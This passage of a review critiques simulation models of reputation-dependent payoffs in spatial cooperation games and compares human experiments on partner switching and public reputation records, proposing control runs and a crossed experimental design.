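Yue and colleagues describe a larger $b$ as a stronger temptation and take the survival of cooperation at $b = 2$ as evidence of robustness. In a donation game, though, a player gains $c$ by defecting whatever the value of $b$. Raising $b$ from 1.1 to 2 adds 0.9 to the payoff from exploiting a cooperator and also to the payoff from mutual cooperation, which rises from 0.1 to 1. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours would earn 4 in the low-value game instead of 0.4. This makes clusters of cooperators much stronger, so a benefit just above the cost would be a harsher test.

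The moving threshold is also a problem because it ranks players against one another, however badly they behave overall. Suppose defection is common and the average reputation is 0.6. Two players with reputations of 0.8 then qualify for the high-value game, where cooperating with each other gives each of them $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$. Two players below the average would get 0.1 each from cooperating in the low-value game. The pair with better reputations is worse off for having qualified, and this can happen whenever the average falls below $b$. A fixed threshold at or above $b$ would prevent it, though few players might qualify at first.

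Yue and colleagues write that two cooperators share the cost, but their matrix subtracts the full $c$ from each player's payoff. If each bore only half, two players with a reputation of 1.5 would get $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ from cooperating in the high-value game. Defecting would still yield 0.75, so cooperating would be the better reply to a cooperator. The same would hold for every pair with a reputation above 1. With the full cost, defecting is the better reply for every pair below 2. The shared-cost game described in the text is therefore much easier for cooperators than the game in the matrix.

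### When larger deals tempt people more

In the matrix, a player's temptation to defect falls as its reputation rises. For two players with the same reputation $\rho$, the gain from switching to defection is $\rho/2 - (\rho - 1) = 1 - \rho/2$, which is 0.5 at a reputation of 1, 0.25 at 1.5 and zero at 2. Players with the best reputations therefore gain nothing from a single act of cheating, even before counting the damage to their reputation.

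In a marketplace, the temptation to cheat usually grows with the value of the deal, as it did for the SIM-card seller who cheated on 700-dollar phones. The model assumes that this temptation does not grow, so it cannot show that using reputation to grant access to larger deals is safe from people who build a reputation in order to misuse it.

The effect of $p$ would reverse if a defector in the high-value game could take a benefit equal to the cooperator's reputation. Against a cooperator with a reputation of 1.5, the defector would get 1.5 in the high-value game and 1.1 in the low-value game. At $p = 0.9$ its expected gain would be $0.9 \times 1.5 + 0.1 \times 1.1 = 1.46$, compared with 0.11 in the original model, so letting badly rated users into large deals would reward them.

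The original payoffs fit a platform that limits how much users can take based on their own records. eBay's limit for new sellers works this way, because it applies regardless of the buyer's reputation. A designer who wants the benefit of a high $p$ has to put the limit on the party who could cheat. If a deal's size depends on the average record of the two parties, a trusted buyer can raise the limit for an untrustworthy seller.

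### When reputation counts as success

The fitness formula gives cooperators a second advantage, independent of the two games. Suppose a cooperator has earned 1 and has a reputation of 1.5, while a neighbouring defector has earned 3 and has a reputation of 0.5. The table gives the defector's chance of copying the cooperator under the Fermi rule with an illustrative noise level of 0.5.

| Payoff weight $m$ | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Chance that the defector copies |
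|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 1.38 | 1.13 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 27% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2% |

The defector has earned three times as much in every row, yet it will probably copy the cooperator whenever $m$ is below a third. At $m = 0$, payoffs don't affect fitness. Cooperating raises reputation, and players copy those with higher reputations, so cooperation spreads. High cooperation at low $m$ therefore follows from the definition of fitness and doesn't show whether reputation solves a social dilemma.

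In *The evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods game with tolerant punishment* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), players on a square lattice can contribute to common pots, and an outside institution fines defectors in groups whose average reputation is below a threshold. Fitness is a weighted sum of payoff and reputation, with the threshold subtracted from the reputation. The Fermi rule uses only the difference between two players' fitness, so this subtraction cancels out and the threshold affects the results only through the fines.

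With a threshold of 0, nobody pays a fine, so reputation does not affect payoffs. Cooperators still took over the whole population when payoff had a weight below 0.36, but cooperation fell quickly from 100% to zero as the weight rose further. Yue and colleagues' population behaves in much the same way as $m$ increases, so the collapse there is not evidence that sorting pairs into two games had sustained cooperation. With a threshold of 4 or more, fines allowed some cooperators to survive at higher payoff weights. The effect of changing payoffs can be seen separately here because the model included a run without fines.

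Adding reputation to fitness can even support cooperators who receive no payoff. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that learn from their own results instead of copying neighbours. Each agent interacts with four neighbours, receiving 1 for mutual cooperation, $b$ (between 1 and 2) for exploiting a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. The agents learn to maximise a weighted sum of payoff and reputation. The reputation term ranges from 0 to $4b$, as the payoff does.

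At an intermediate weight on reputation, the population settled into a checkerboard-like pattern, with cooperators and defectors on alternating sites and about 60% cooperation overall. In a perfect checkerboard, a cooperator has four defecting neighbours and a payoff of 0, while a defector has four cooperating neighbours and a payoff of $4b$. If reputation has a weight of 0.6, a cooperator with the maximum reputation score has a fitness of $0.6 \times 4b = 2.4b$, and a defector with a score of zero has a fitness of $0.4 \times 4b = 1.6b$. The cooperators are ahead only because the model includes reputation in fitness. When fitness depended only on reputation, nearly everybody cooperated at every level of temptation.

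Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents with poor reputations should experiment more than those with good ones. They then removed reputation from fitness but still let it control how much agents experimented. Cooperation was lower than in the runs that rewarded reputation directly. But compared with runs where all agents experimented equally, cooperation was still higher when agents with poor reputations experimented more, and lower when they experimented less. This test separates the effect of reputation on learning from its effect as a reward. Yue and colleagues' model needs the same test to isolate the effect of reputation on games.

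There is a reasonable case for including reputation in fitness. Li and colleagues argue that payoff measures immediate gains, while a good reputation brings later ones, such as better partners and more opportunities. But whether those later gains are enough to make up for what cooperators give up is the question a model of reputation has to answer, so it shouldn't be assumed. Including reputation in fitness also counts some gains twice in Yue and colleagues' model, where a good reputation already changes the payoffs. People may also imitate those they respect, even if they aren't the richest, but using this to justify the change requires measuring how strongly people weigh reputation when they copy others, and the model doesn't determine the value of $m$.

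### Multiplying payoff by reputation

Some models multiply payoff by reputation instead of adding the two. Reputation then cannot replace payoff entirely, but a higher reputation makes a negative payoff worse. In the model of Feng, Han and colleagues (2024), fitness is payoff times a reputation between 0 and 2. Mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1, exploiting a cooperator gives $1 + r$, being exploited gives $-r$, and mutual defection gives 0.

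A good reputation can leave a cooperator at the edge of a cluster worse off, because fitness is payoff multiplied by reputation and the payoff there can be negative. With $r = 0.7$, a cooperator with one cooperating and three defecting neighbours has a payoff of $1 - 2.1 = -1.1$. Its fitness is −2.2 if its reputation is 2, but −0.55 if its reputation is 0.5. A defector with a reputation of 0 has a fitness of 0 whatever its payoff.

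This may partly explain why, in Feng and colleagues' model, larger changes in reputation after each act increased cooperation when the temptation $r$ was low but reduced it when $r$ was above about 0.5. They attribute the reduction to large changes quickly destroying reputations under strong temptation. Both explanations could be true, and running the model with all payoffs shifted above zero would show how much the negative payoffs matter.

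Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games*, use a milder reputation multiplier in a model of performance pay. The model splits part of each common pot equally among all members and divides the rest according to scores that reward cooperation. It then raises or lowers each player's payoff depending on how far the player's reputation is from the population average, with a strength $\beta$. In the control run, $\beta = 0$, so reputation had no effect on fitness. With half of each pot shared equally, cooperators in that run survived only if the pot's multiplier was above 2.7. A larger $\beta$ lowered this threshold.

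Here reputation could only strengthen an advantage that cooperators already had. With a multiplier of 3 and $\beta = 0.6$, cooperators formed growing clusters when 75% of the pot was shared equally, but died out when 95% was. When nearly everything is shared equally, defectors earn about as much as the cooperators beside them or more, and magnifying the payoffs cannot put the cooperators ahead. Magnification even makes a lone cooperator worse off. With equal sharing and a multiplier of 3, the cooperator gets back 0.6 of its contribution in each of five groups, for a total payoff of −2. If its reputation is 20 (the maximum), the average is 10 and $\beta = 1$, its fitness becomes −3.

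### Changing payoffs without changing what players copy

In some models, reputation affects the payoffs, but players still choose whom to copy by payoff alone, so reputation can increase cooperation only by changing the payoffs. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built such a model for groups of five on a lattice in *Reputation-based synergy and discounting mechanism promotes cooperation*. Reputation runs from 0 to 100, rising by 1 with each cooperative act and falling by 1 with each defection. If a group's average reputation is at least 50, each additional contribution to the pot is worth $1 + \delta$ times as much as the one before. Otherwise, it is worth $1 - \delta$ times as much.

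With a pot multiplier of 4, $\delta = 0.1$ and three contributors, a cooperator nets 1.65 in a group with a good reputation and 1.17 in a group with a bad one. If stakes did not depend on reputation, it would net 1.4 in either. With a multiplier of 3.5, cooperators died out at $\delta = 0$, coexisted with defectors at $\delta = 0.05$ and took over at $\delta = 0.15$. This is better evidence for reputation-dependent stakes than the results of Yue and colleagues, because cooperators here gained no fitness from reputation itself.

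However, part of the success comes from removing the dilemma. With a multiplier of 3.5, a member who contributes 1 to a well-reputed group with $n$ other contributors gets back $0.7 \times (1+\delta)^n$. At $\delta = 0.15$ and $n = 3$, the return is 1.06, so the member gains by contributing. At $\delta = 0.05$, the return is only 0.85 even when all four other members contribute, so the dilemma remains. The coexistence at 0.05 is therefore a more informative result than the complete takeover at 0.15.

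A reputation threshold can also be too strict. Zhu and colleagues found that raising the threshold widened the gap between the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors but lowered the population's overall payoff. Beyond a certain threshold, cooperation disappeared abruptly. A designer who checked only whether good users earn more than bad ones might therefore conclude that the stricter rule was working.

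In *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), reputation has two effects that can be switched off separately. A group's multiplier rises with the reputation of the player at its centre, by up to $\beta$. Players also prefer to look at well-reputed neighbours when deciding whom to copy, but whether they then copy depends only on payoffs. With a basic multiplier of 2 and $\beta = 0$, so that reputation did not affect the multiplier, everyone ended up defecting, even though players still looked mainly at neighbours with good reputations.

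At $\beta = 2$, well-reputed groups have a multiplier of 4, and large clusters of cooperators formed and persisted. Contributors still got back only 0.8 of each unit they contributed. In Zhu and colleagues' runs on the same kind of lattice without any reputation effect, cooperators survived once the multiplier was above 3.74, so a multiplier of 4 might sustain clusters even without reputation. At $\beta = 5$, where average reputation came close to its maximum, the multiplier for the best groups is 7. Each unit contributed then returns 1.4 to the contributor, so those groups no longer face a dilemma, as with the highest values of $\delta$.

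Zhu and colleagues' figure of 3.74 also provides a rough baseline for measuring the effect of including reputation in fitness. In the model with fines, when the fines were set to zero and payoff and reputation had equal weights, cooperators survived with a multiplier of 2.8. Both models use the same lattice, group size and noise level. Rewarding reputation in the copying rule lowered the required multiplier by about a quarter without making contributions more productive.

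### Network shape or number of neighbours

Yue and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse on the small-world network to its long links spreading defection quickly. But their two networks may also differ in how many neighbours players have. Players in the small-world network have ten on average, though the paper doesn't give the number for the lattice. He and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Yue model, used a lattice of the same size with four neighbours per player. If Yue's lattice was built the same way, players in the small-world network had two and a half times as many neighbours on average.

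The number of neighbours alone could produce much of the difference. If players add up their payoffs over all neighbours, as they do in the group's related models, a defector with ten neighbours can collect far more than one with four. Reputation does not grow with the number of neighbours, because its maximum is 2 on either network. One point of reputation offsets $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ units of payoff at the collapse on the lattice ($m = 0.4$) and 3 units at the collapse on the small-world network ($m = 0.25$).

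If the payoff that reputation has to offset grows in proportion to the number of neighbours, the second figure should be $1.5 \times 2.5 = 3.75$, and the collapse should come at about $m = 0.21$. This is close to the observed 0.25, even though the estimate assumes that network shape has no effect. The estimate is crude, but it shows that the two simulations are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Dividing payoffs by the number of neighbours, or rescaling reputation to the same range as payoff as Li and colleagues did for their learning agents, would give $m$ the same meaning on both networks.

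The high rewiring rate also makes the small-world label doubtful. A triangle of three mutual neighbours survives only if none of its links moves. When half the links move, about one triangle in eight survives, so few of the tight clusters that distinguish a small-world network from a random one remain.

In studies that compared them, whether the lattice or the small-world network supported more cooperation depended on the rest of the model. In Zhang and colleagues' neighbour-based reputation model, players had four neighbours on average on both networks. Cooperators took over both once the two games' benefits differed by more than 1.6 times the cost, but the level of cooperation responded more sharply to the weight on reputation on the small-world network. In the performance-pay model, with 90% of the pot shared equally, cooperation recovered on the lattice but failed on the small-world network.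 In He and colleagues' model, when the dilemma was severe, clusters took longer to form on the small-world network, but cooperation ended slightly higher than on the lattice.

### Runs that would separate the causes

The links in Yue and colleagues' model never change, and no player can refuse a game, so the model does not test partner choice, which they mention as one of the things reputation affects. Testing it would take a version in which players can drop neighbours with bad reputations, as in partner-switching models. The players also do not practise indirect reciprocity, because they do not look at a partner's record before deciding whether to help.

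Other questions need only small changes to the existing simulation:

| Run | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Every pair plays the low-value game, with $m$ varied as before | How much cooperation comes from counting reputation as fitness? |
| $m = 1$, with $p$ varied from 0 to 1 | Can sorting pairs into games sustain cooperation if players copy payoffs alone? |
| $m = 1$, with the same mix of games assigned at random | Does the link between reputation and the game matter, or only the mix? |
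| A fixed reputation threshold | Do results depend on promoting the best of a bad population? |
| Exploiting a cooperator pays the same whatever the defector's reputation | Does a higher $p$ still help when defectors can profit from large deals? |
| Cooperators split the cost in the high-value game | Do the results depend on which version of the cost applies? |
| Lattice and small-world network with the same number of neighbours | Does network shape matter once players have equally many links? |
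| Repeated runs reported one by one near the collapse | Does an average hide runs in which cooperation fails completely? |

Yue and colleagues came close to the second of these runs. They included $m = 1$ when they varied the initial reputations, with $p = 0.9$ and $b = 1.5$, but they used it to compare starting conditions. In their other results, average reputation on the small-world network had already dropped sharply by $m = 0.8$, so sorting pairs into games probably cannot sustain cooperation there by itself. The decline was gentler on the lattice, where it is less clear whether sorting would be enough.

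The first two runs work best as parts of a single experiment with four conditions: reputation affects fitness only, the choice of game only, both, or neither. Suppose, for illustration, that cooperation is 70% with fitness only, 10% with the choice of game only, 90% with both and 0% with neither. Letting reputation decide the game then adds 10 percentage points when players choose whom to copy by payoff alone, and 20 when they also consider reputation. Someone who saw only the 90% could credit all of it to reputation-dependent stakes, even though cooperation would reach 70% without them.

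## Testing on people whether reputation or partner switching sustains cooperation

In the models of partner switching, players can leave a partner and know something about how partners behave. Experimenters can give people either one without the other. In most network experiments, participants play a prisoner's dilemma with all their neighbours for 11 to 40 rounds, choose one move that applies to every neighbour, and earn money according to their points. The results depend heavily on whether participants learn only how many of their partners cooperated, what each partner did, or what everybody in the group did.

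### Changing partners often or rarely

*Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) reports one of the first of these experiments. According to Yan's (2014) thesis, *A Computational Game-Theoretic Study of Reputation*, groups of 20 played 11 rounds. In each round, either 10% or 30% of all possible links could be changed, and players knew each other's last move. At the 30% rate, the level of cooperation stayed at about 0.6, according to *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure with Unreliable Reputation* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016). At the 10% rate, it was no higher than in a fixed network.

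Chance decided which links came up, so the apparent threshold may reflect how long players had to wait. At the slower rate, a cooperator linked to a defector would wait ten rounds on average for that link to come up, nearly the whole game. At the faster rate, the average wait was about three rounds.

Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let players choose which links to change. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds, and everyone started with five partners. Depending on the condition, each player could make one, three or five changes after every round, every third round or every sixth. Players could cut a link on their own but needed the other player's agreement to form a new one. When they could make changes after every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, while it declined in fixed networks.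 Cooperation collapsed near the end because players knew which round would be the last.

One partner change every three rounds, or three in the whole game, was enough to increase cooperation significantly, and additional changes helped less and less. A platform whose users can choose whom to drop may therefore need much less switching than Rand's experiment suggests. However, the 94 groups drew on only 108 people, so the average participant played about 21 games. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the conditions and corrected for experience, but newcomers might still use partner changes less skilfully.

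Shirado and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, tested 1,529 people in 90 networks and found the most cooperation at intermediate rates of partner switching. When links changed too slowly, people kept many links, including links to defectors. Yan notes that players in this experiment could form links without the other side's agreement. A defector could therefore link to cooperators, as Dirk did to Cora in the earlier example, which may be one reason fast switching was less useful here than in Wang's experiment.

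### When it pays to drop a defector

Cooperators in Wang's first set of games had little reason to drop anyone. A cooperator earned 4 points from a cooperating partner and lost 1 to a defecting one. Adding or dropping a partner used up one change, so a cooperator gained four times as much by adding a cooperator as by dropping a defector. Only 10% of changes were deletions. When a few players began to defect late in the game, cooperators who met them tended to start defecting too instead of dropping them.

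Wang and colleagues then raised the cooperator's loss to 5 points and made two linked defectors lose 1 point each instead of gaining 1. Dropping a defector now saved more points than linking to a new cooperator would add. Deletions rose to 22% of changes, and cooperation was close to 100% until shortly before the end.

In a fixed network only the differences between payoffs affect a player's choice, but when players can cut links, it also matters whether a link pays more than having no link. A designer who relies on users to drop cheaters has to make a link with a cheater worse than having no link.

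### Hiding who did what

All three experiments gave participants some information about past moves. In Wang's fixed networks, participants could see everybody's last five moves, but cooperation still declined, so public records were not enough without the freedom to leave. Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015) removed the records in *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* to test whether the freedom to leave is enough on its own.

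They had 243 people play 25 rounds in groups of 17 to 25, without telling them how many rounds there would be. Everyone began with four neighbours. A cooperator earned 7 points from each cooperating neighbour and a defector earned 10, while neither earned anything from a defecting neighbour. After each round, players could cut any of their links and propose up to five new ones. Depending on the condition, they saw zero, one, three or five past moves of every participant. Those who saw none learned how many of their neighbours had cooperated but not which ones.

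| Past moves shown | Cooperation over all rounds | Links cut per player per round | Share of possible links in place at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 1.15 | 85% |
| 1 | 49% | 1.61 | 61% |
| 3 | 58% | 0.88 | 61% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.84 | 61% |

Without records, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 20%, while with them it stayed roughly constant at 50% to 60%. Players without records could still switch partners, and they cut more links per round than players who saw three or five moves, but they could not target defectors. Since a link to a defector did not lower their payoff, they did best by forming as many links as possible, and ended up connected to nearly everybody.

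Cuesta and colleagues report margins of error under one percentage point for each cooperation rate, but these are calculated as if every decision were independent. The roughly 3,000 decisions per condition came from about six groups, and people in the same group influence each other. The gap between 24% and 49% is large enough to hold up with wider margins, but the gap between one past move and three is less certain.

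The experiment also shows how people turn a record into a judgement. Whether players accepted a proposed link depended on two features of the proposer's record, which the researchers combine as

$$r = w\,C_{\text{last}} + (1 - w)\,\bar{C}.$$

Here $C_{\text{last}}$ is 1 if the proposer cooperated in the last round and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{C}$ is the share of cooperative moves in the visible record. The weight $w$ on the last move was 0.28 when players saw three moves and about one sixth when they saw five. Suppose one player cooperated in three of the last five rounds but defected in the latest, while another cooperated in only two, including the latest. The first scores $\frac{5}{6} \times \frac{3}{5} = 0.5$ and the second $\frac{5}{6} \times \frac{2}{5} + \frac{1}{6} = 0.5$, and players accepted them about equally often.

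Cuesta and colleagues recommend that online marketplaces show the last transaction alongside the average. This would make a recent fraud easy to notice, but a cheat could repair much of the damage to their reputation with one small honest sale, so the value of the last transaction should also be shown.

The study has no condition with fixed partners, so its conclusion that switching without records does no better than a rigid network rests on a comparison with earlier experiments that used the same payoffs. Removing records also took away two kinds of knowledge at once. Players knew nothing about strangers, and they couldn't tell which of their own partners had just cheated them. A customer needs only the second kind of knowledge to leave a dishonest shop.

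### Records of strangers

Gallo and Yan (2015) varied only what participants knew beyond their own neighbours' recent moves (*The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*). They recruited 364 people online and divided them into groups of 13, with seven groups in each of four conditions. Each round, participants cut and proposed links, approved or refused proposals, and then chose one move to play with everyone they were linked to. In the basic condition, they saw their neighbours' last five moves. The other three conditions also showed them everyone's last five moves, a map of who was linked to whom, or both.

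Antonioni and colleagues report that cooperation was about 0.3 when people saw only their neighbours' records and 0.5 to 0.6 when they saw everybody's. The map did not change the overall level of cooperation. Combined with public records, however, it led cooperators to form their own community, where each interaction was worth 23% more than in the less cooperative one, according to the University of Cambridge's account, *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* (2015).

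In the basic condition, people could leave their partners at will and knew how those partners had behaved, but they still cooperated less than a third of the time. Public records of how strangers had behaved helped them find better partners, not just decide whom to leave. The evidence is moderately strong. In Yan's analysis, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 0.047 for public records alone and 0.013 for public records with the map.

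In *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022) varied how reliable reputations were and how quickly partners could change. Uncertain reputations reduced cooperation significantly, while faster partner change had only a secondary effect. When reputations were uncertain, people were less willing to cut or refuse links, which made it harder for clusters of cooperators to form. This leniency was significant only when partners could change quickly.

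### Records in groups that nobody can leave

Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, removed the option to leave a partner. They divided 156 students into 26 groups of six. In each of 40 rounds, the computer matched everyone with two others from the group, and players chose a separate move for each. Half the groups saw only the outcomes of their own games, and the other half saw every outcome in the group. The payoffs were 60, 40, 20 and 0 points, equivalent to a donation game with a benefit of 40 and a cost of 20 after adding 20 points to every outcome.

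Public records made no significant difference to cooperation. In rounds 30 to 35, the cooperation rate was about 50% in both conditions at one university. At a second university, it was 28% in one condition and 35% in the other. Over the first 35 rounds, groups with public records cooperated slightly less at the first university and slightly more at the second, with almost no difference in the pooled data.

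Corten and colleagues tested a model by Werner Raub and Jeroen Weesie in which players cooperate until they learn that a partner has defected, and then defect on that partner for good. If nobody shares information, a defector can exploit each of the five other players once. If everybody does, all five stop cooperating with the defector after the first round. Cooperation is therefore stable if the probability that the game continues after each round is above 1/2 when records are shared, or above 5/7 when they are not.

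Those probabilities correspond to games lasting 2 and 3.5 rounds on average. A 40-round game is far longer, so the model allows cooperation in both conditions and shared records can add little. Games averaging around two or three rounds would be a sharper test.

The experiment also had too few groups to detect small effects reliably. Corten and colleagues calculate that five groups would be enough to detect a difference of 19 percentage points, the size found in an earlier experiment, if the standard deviation between groups were 10 points. In their own final rounds, the standard deviation averaged about 13 points. With 13 groups in each condition, that gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 14 points. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect of public records in small fixed groups, but it could have missed a gain of five or ten points.

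Corten and colleagues suggest that public records may harm cooperation as well as help it. When everybody learns of a defection, everybody can retaliate, even if the player defected by mistake. Without public records, the damage is limited to the two players involved.

### The dispute over the last move

Together, these results suggest that people need both the freedom to leave and knowledge of others' conduct to sustain cooperation. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (Melamed, Harrell and Simpson, 2018) challenged the need for knowledge of others' conduct. The study recruited 2,675 people online and assigned them to fixed or changeable networks with an average of four neighbours. Cooperating cost 50 units per partner and gave each partner 100, so the game was the same as Corten's apart from the scale and the added constant. Players in the changeable networks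 received either no, local or global reputational information when they looked for new partners.

After two or three of the 16 rounds, nearly everyone in the changeable networks cooperated in every information condition. The benefit was only twice the cost, so the rule $b/c > k$ would not predict cooperation in a fixed network with four neighbours. Melamed and colleagues concluded that reputations matter for choosing partners but that "cooperation levels are driven purely by dynamics".

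An earlier experiment, *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, by Fehl and colleagues (2011), provides similar evidence. Players knew only their neighbours' last moves, and a random player replaced anyone they dropped. Cooperation was still higher than in fixed networks, and cooperators formed clusters.

In *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks*, Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018) replied that Melamed's experiment had no condition without reputation. Its "no reputation" condition hid the records of potential partners when players proposed and accepted links. But players saw each current partner's last move before choosing their own move, and again before deciding which link to cut. Someone who knows that a partner has just defected has good reason to replace that partner with a stranger, and players who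 expect this have a strong reason to cooperate. In Cuesta and colleagues' own experiment, where nobody could identify a defector, cooperation declined rapidly.

The payoffs support this reasoning. A cooperator in Melamed's game loses 50 units per round to a defecting partner. If a share $x$ of the population cooperates, a random replacement brings $100x - 50$ units per round on average, which is better for any $x$ above zero. A player can therefore expect to gain from dropping a defector without knowing anything about the replacement. The threat of being dropped also gives players a reason to cooperate, because defecting on a cooperator saves 50 units once but, if the partner then ends the link, loses 50 units in every later round.

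Whether a partner's last move counts as reputation depends partly on the definition. It was information about past conduct, and since players made one move for all their neighbours, it showed how the partner had treated everybody. But people who remember how a partner treated them don't need a reputation system. The two findings are compatible if we consider what players knew. Switching fails when players can't tell which partners defected, and in Melamed's setting, the records of strangers added nothing once players could tell.

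Even that narrower reading of Melamed's result conflicts with Gallo and Yan's. Their participants knew their neighbours' records and cooperated almost twice as much when they also saw strangers' records. Cuesta and colleagues do not resolve this conflict in their 2018 reply. They argue that reputation is necessary for stable cooperation but that the amount of reputational information makes little difference, and they cite Gallo and Yan in support, although Gallo and Yan found a large difference.

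One likely reason for the conflict is that nearly everybody in Melamed's changeable networks cooperated without strangers' records, so there was no room for improvement. Records can't raise cooperation from 100%, but they can raise it from 30%. Another likely reason is how much players gained from dropping a defector, which differed greatly between experiments:

| Experiment | Cooperator's payoff from a cooperating partner | Cooperator's payoff from a defecting partner | Cooperation when players could switch and saw records |
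|---|---|---|---|
| Cuesta and colleagues (2015) | 7 | 0 | 50–60% |
| Wang and colleagues, first payoffs | 4 | −1 | 80–100%, then a collapse |
| Melamed and colleagues | 50 | −50 | nearly 100% |
| Wang and colleagues, second payoffs | 4 | −5 | nearly 100% until shortly before the end |

Cooperation was higher where the loss from a defecting partner was larger relative to the gain from a cooperating one. Cuesta and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and Wang's to their payoffs. The experiments also differ in group size, length and recruitment, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the change that Wang and colleagues observed when they changed little besides the payoffs.

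### The follow-up experiment

Later that year, in *The strength of dynamic ties*, Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018) restated the claim that switching partners helps cooperation even without reputations. They tested both switching and reputations on 334 students in 20 networks. The students in each network played 12 rounds with fixed links, 12 with changeable links and 12 with half of each, in random order. Every third round, players could replace one changeable link. In half of the networks, players choosing a new partner saw how often each candidate had cooperated. The table gives the cooperation rates in the last three rounds.

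| | Candidates' records hidden | Candidates' records shown |
|---|---|---|
| All links changeable | 92% | 98% |
| Half of the links changeable | 86% | 90% |
| All links fixed | 70% | 73% |

Being able to change links raised cooperation by 22 to 25 percentage points, and records raised it by 3 to 6. Unlike in Melamed's experiment, the effect of records was statistically significant. But players saw records only when choosing a new partner, which nobody did in the fixed networks, so the three-point difference there must come from chance or from habits that participants carried over from the other phases. The true effect of records may therefore be smaller than the six points in the fully changeable networks. It could not have been much larger, because cooperation in those networks was already 92% without records.

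In mixed networks, players cooperated on 81% of the links that neither side could cut, more than in fully fixed networks. Players whom a partner had just dropped also cooperated more in the next round. These results suggest that switching is so effective because people learn from being dropped and cooperate more even with partners who can't leave, as well as because cooperators find each other. The spillover to links that couldn't be cut was equally strong with and without records.

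In Melamed's earlier experiment, when participants chose a separate move for each partner, cooperation was as high in fixed networks as in changeable ones. Harrell and colleagues also let participants choose separate moves, but cooperation in their fixed networks stayed about 20 points lower than in their changeable ones. People chose separate moves in Corten's groups too, and cooperation in the late rounds was no higher than about 50%. Choosing a separate move for each partner can therefore replace the freedom to leave in some settings, but not reliably.

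The effect of partner switching may also depend on the participants. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, changeable networks significantly increased cooperation among people with prosocial preferences but not among egoists. However, in networks made up of one type, the estimated effect for egoists was about two thirds as large as for prosocial people, so this is weak evidence that switching doesn't work on egoists.

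### No information, with free and fixed partners

Sorting the experiments by what players knew and whether they could leave shows where the evidence is missing. The figures come from different games and populations, so only comparisons within one experiment are safe.

| What players knew | Fixed partners | Free to change partners |
|---|---|---|
| How many partners cooperated, but not which | no result | falls to about 20% (Cuesta) |
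| Own partners' conduct | 70% (Harrell); 28–50% (Corten) | 92% (Harrell); nearly 100% (Melamed); about 30% (Gallo and Yan) |
| Everybody's conduct | declines (Wang); 28–50% (Corten) | 80–100% (Wang); 50–60% (Cuesta; Gallo and Yan) |

An experiment that crosses the first two rows with the two columns, using one game and one pool of participants, would settle the dispute. If partner switching works by itself, people who can leave should cooperate more than people who can't, even when neither group can identify defectors. Cuesta's result makes this unlikely. If switching works only when people know about their partners, the gain should appear only in the second row. Adding the third row would measure what a public reputation system contributes beyond people's own experience, which a platform needs to know when deciding whether to build one.

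The condition without information has to hide scores and also give participants new labels every round, so that they cannot recognise anyone. Participants also need to make one move for all partners, because separate moves would let them respond to a partner they had identified some other way. A cooperator should lose payoff by keeping a link to a defector. With Cuesta's payoffs, a cooperator gains nothing by leaving a defector, so a weak effect of switching might only mean that participants had no reason to leave. The benefit of cooperation should also be below the level at which fixed networks might sustain cooperation on their own. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* lists low benefits relative to costs as one possible reason why network structure alone has failed to sustain cooperation in experiments.

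The test would not have to be large. Suppose switching adds 30 points when players know what their partners did and nothing when they don't, and the standard deviation between groups is 13 points, as in Corten's final rounds. Six or seven groups in each of the four conditions should then be enough, or roughly 500 people in groups of 20. If knowing what partners did changed the effect of switching by only 14 points, the test would need about 26 groups per condition, or some 2,000 people, which is still fewer than Melamed and colleagues recruited.

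Some experiments come near this design. Solimine and Boosey (2021), in *Resource Sharing on Endogenous Networks*, let players form links freely and varied whether players learned who was sharing with them, which significantly affected efficiency. This matches the comparison between the first two rows, but only for people who can choose their partners. Corten's group presented an experiment on information and partner choice together in *Cooperation and Reputation in Dynamic Networks* (2014), and in 2016 they still called for research to separate the two. Observing people's existing relationships can't separate them. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* finds that people cooperate with those in good standing, but its data are correlational, and people may be in good standing because others cooperate with them.

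### One game for every pair

In nearly all these experiments, every pair plays the same game throughout. Antonioni and colleagues kept Cuesta's payoffs for every pair when they studied faked reputations. The nine experiments that Tsvetkova (2021) reanalysed for inequality in *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* were also repeated social dilemmas. Wang and colleagues varied the payoffs between groups but not within them. *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* studies differences in wealth, which change what players can afford but not necessarily what an interaction is worth.

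Hauser and colleagues (2016) came closer by having the same people play two games. After each round of a public goods game in groups of about 39, participants played a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbours on a ring. When they knew how much their neighbours had contributed, they cooperated less with those who gave little, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had defected on them. Contributions held up in this condition but declined sharply in a control condition that hid the neighbours' contributions.

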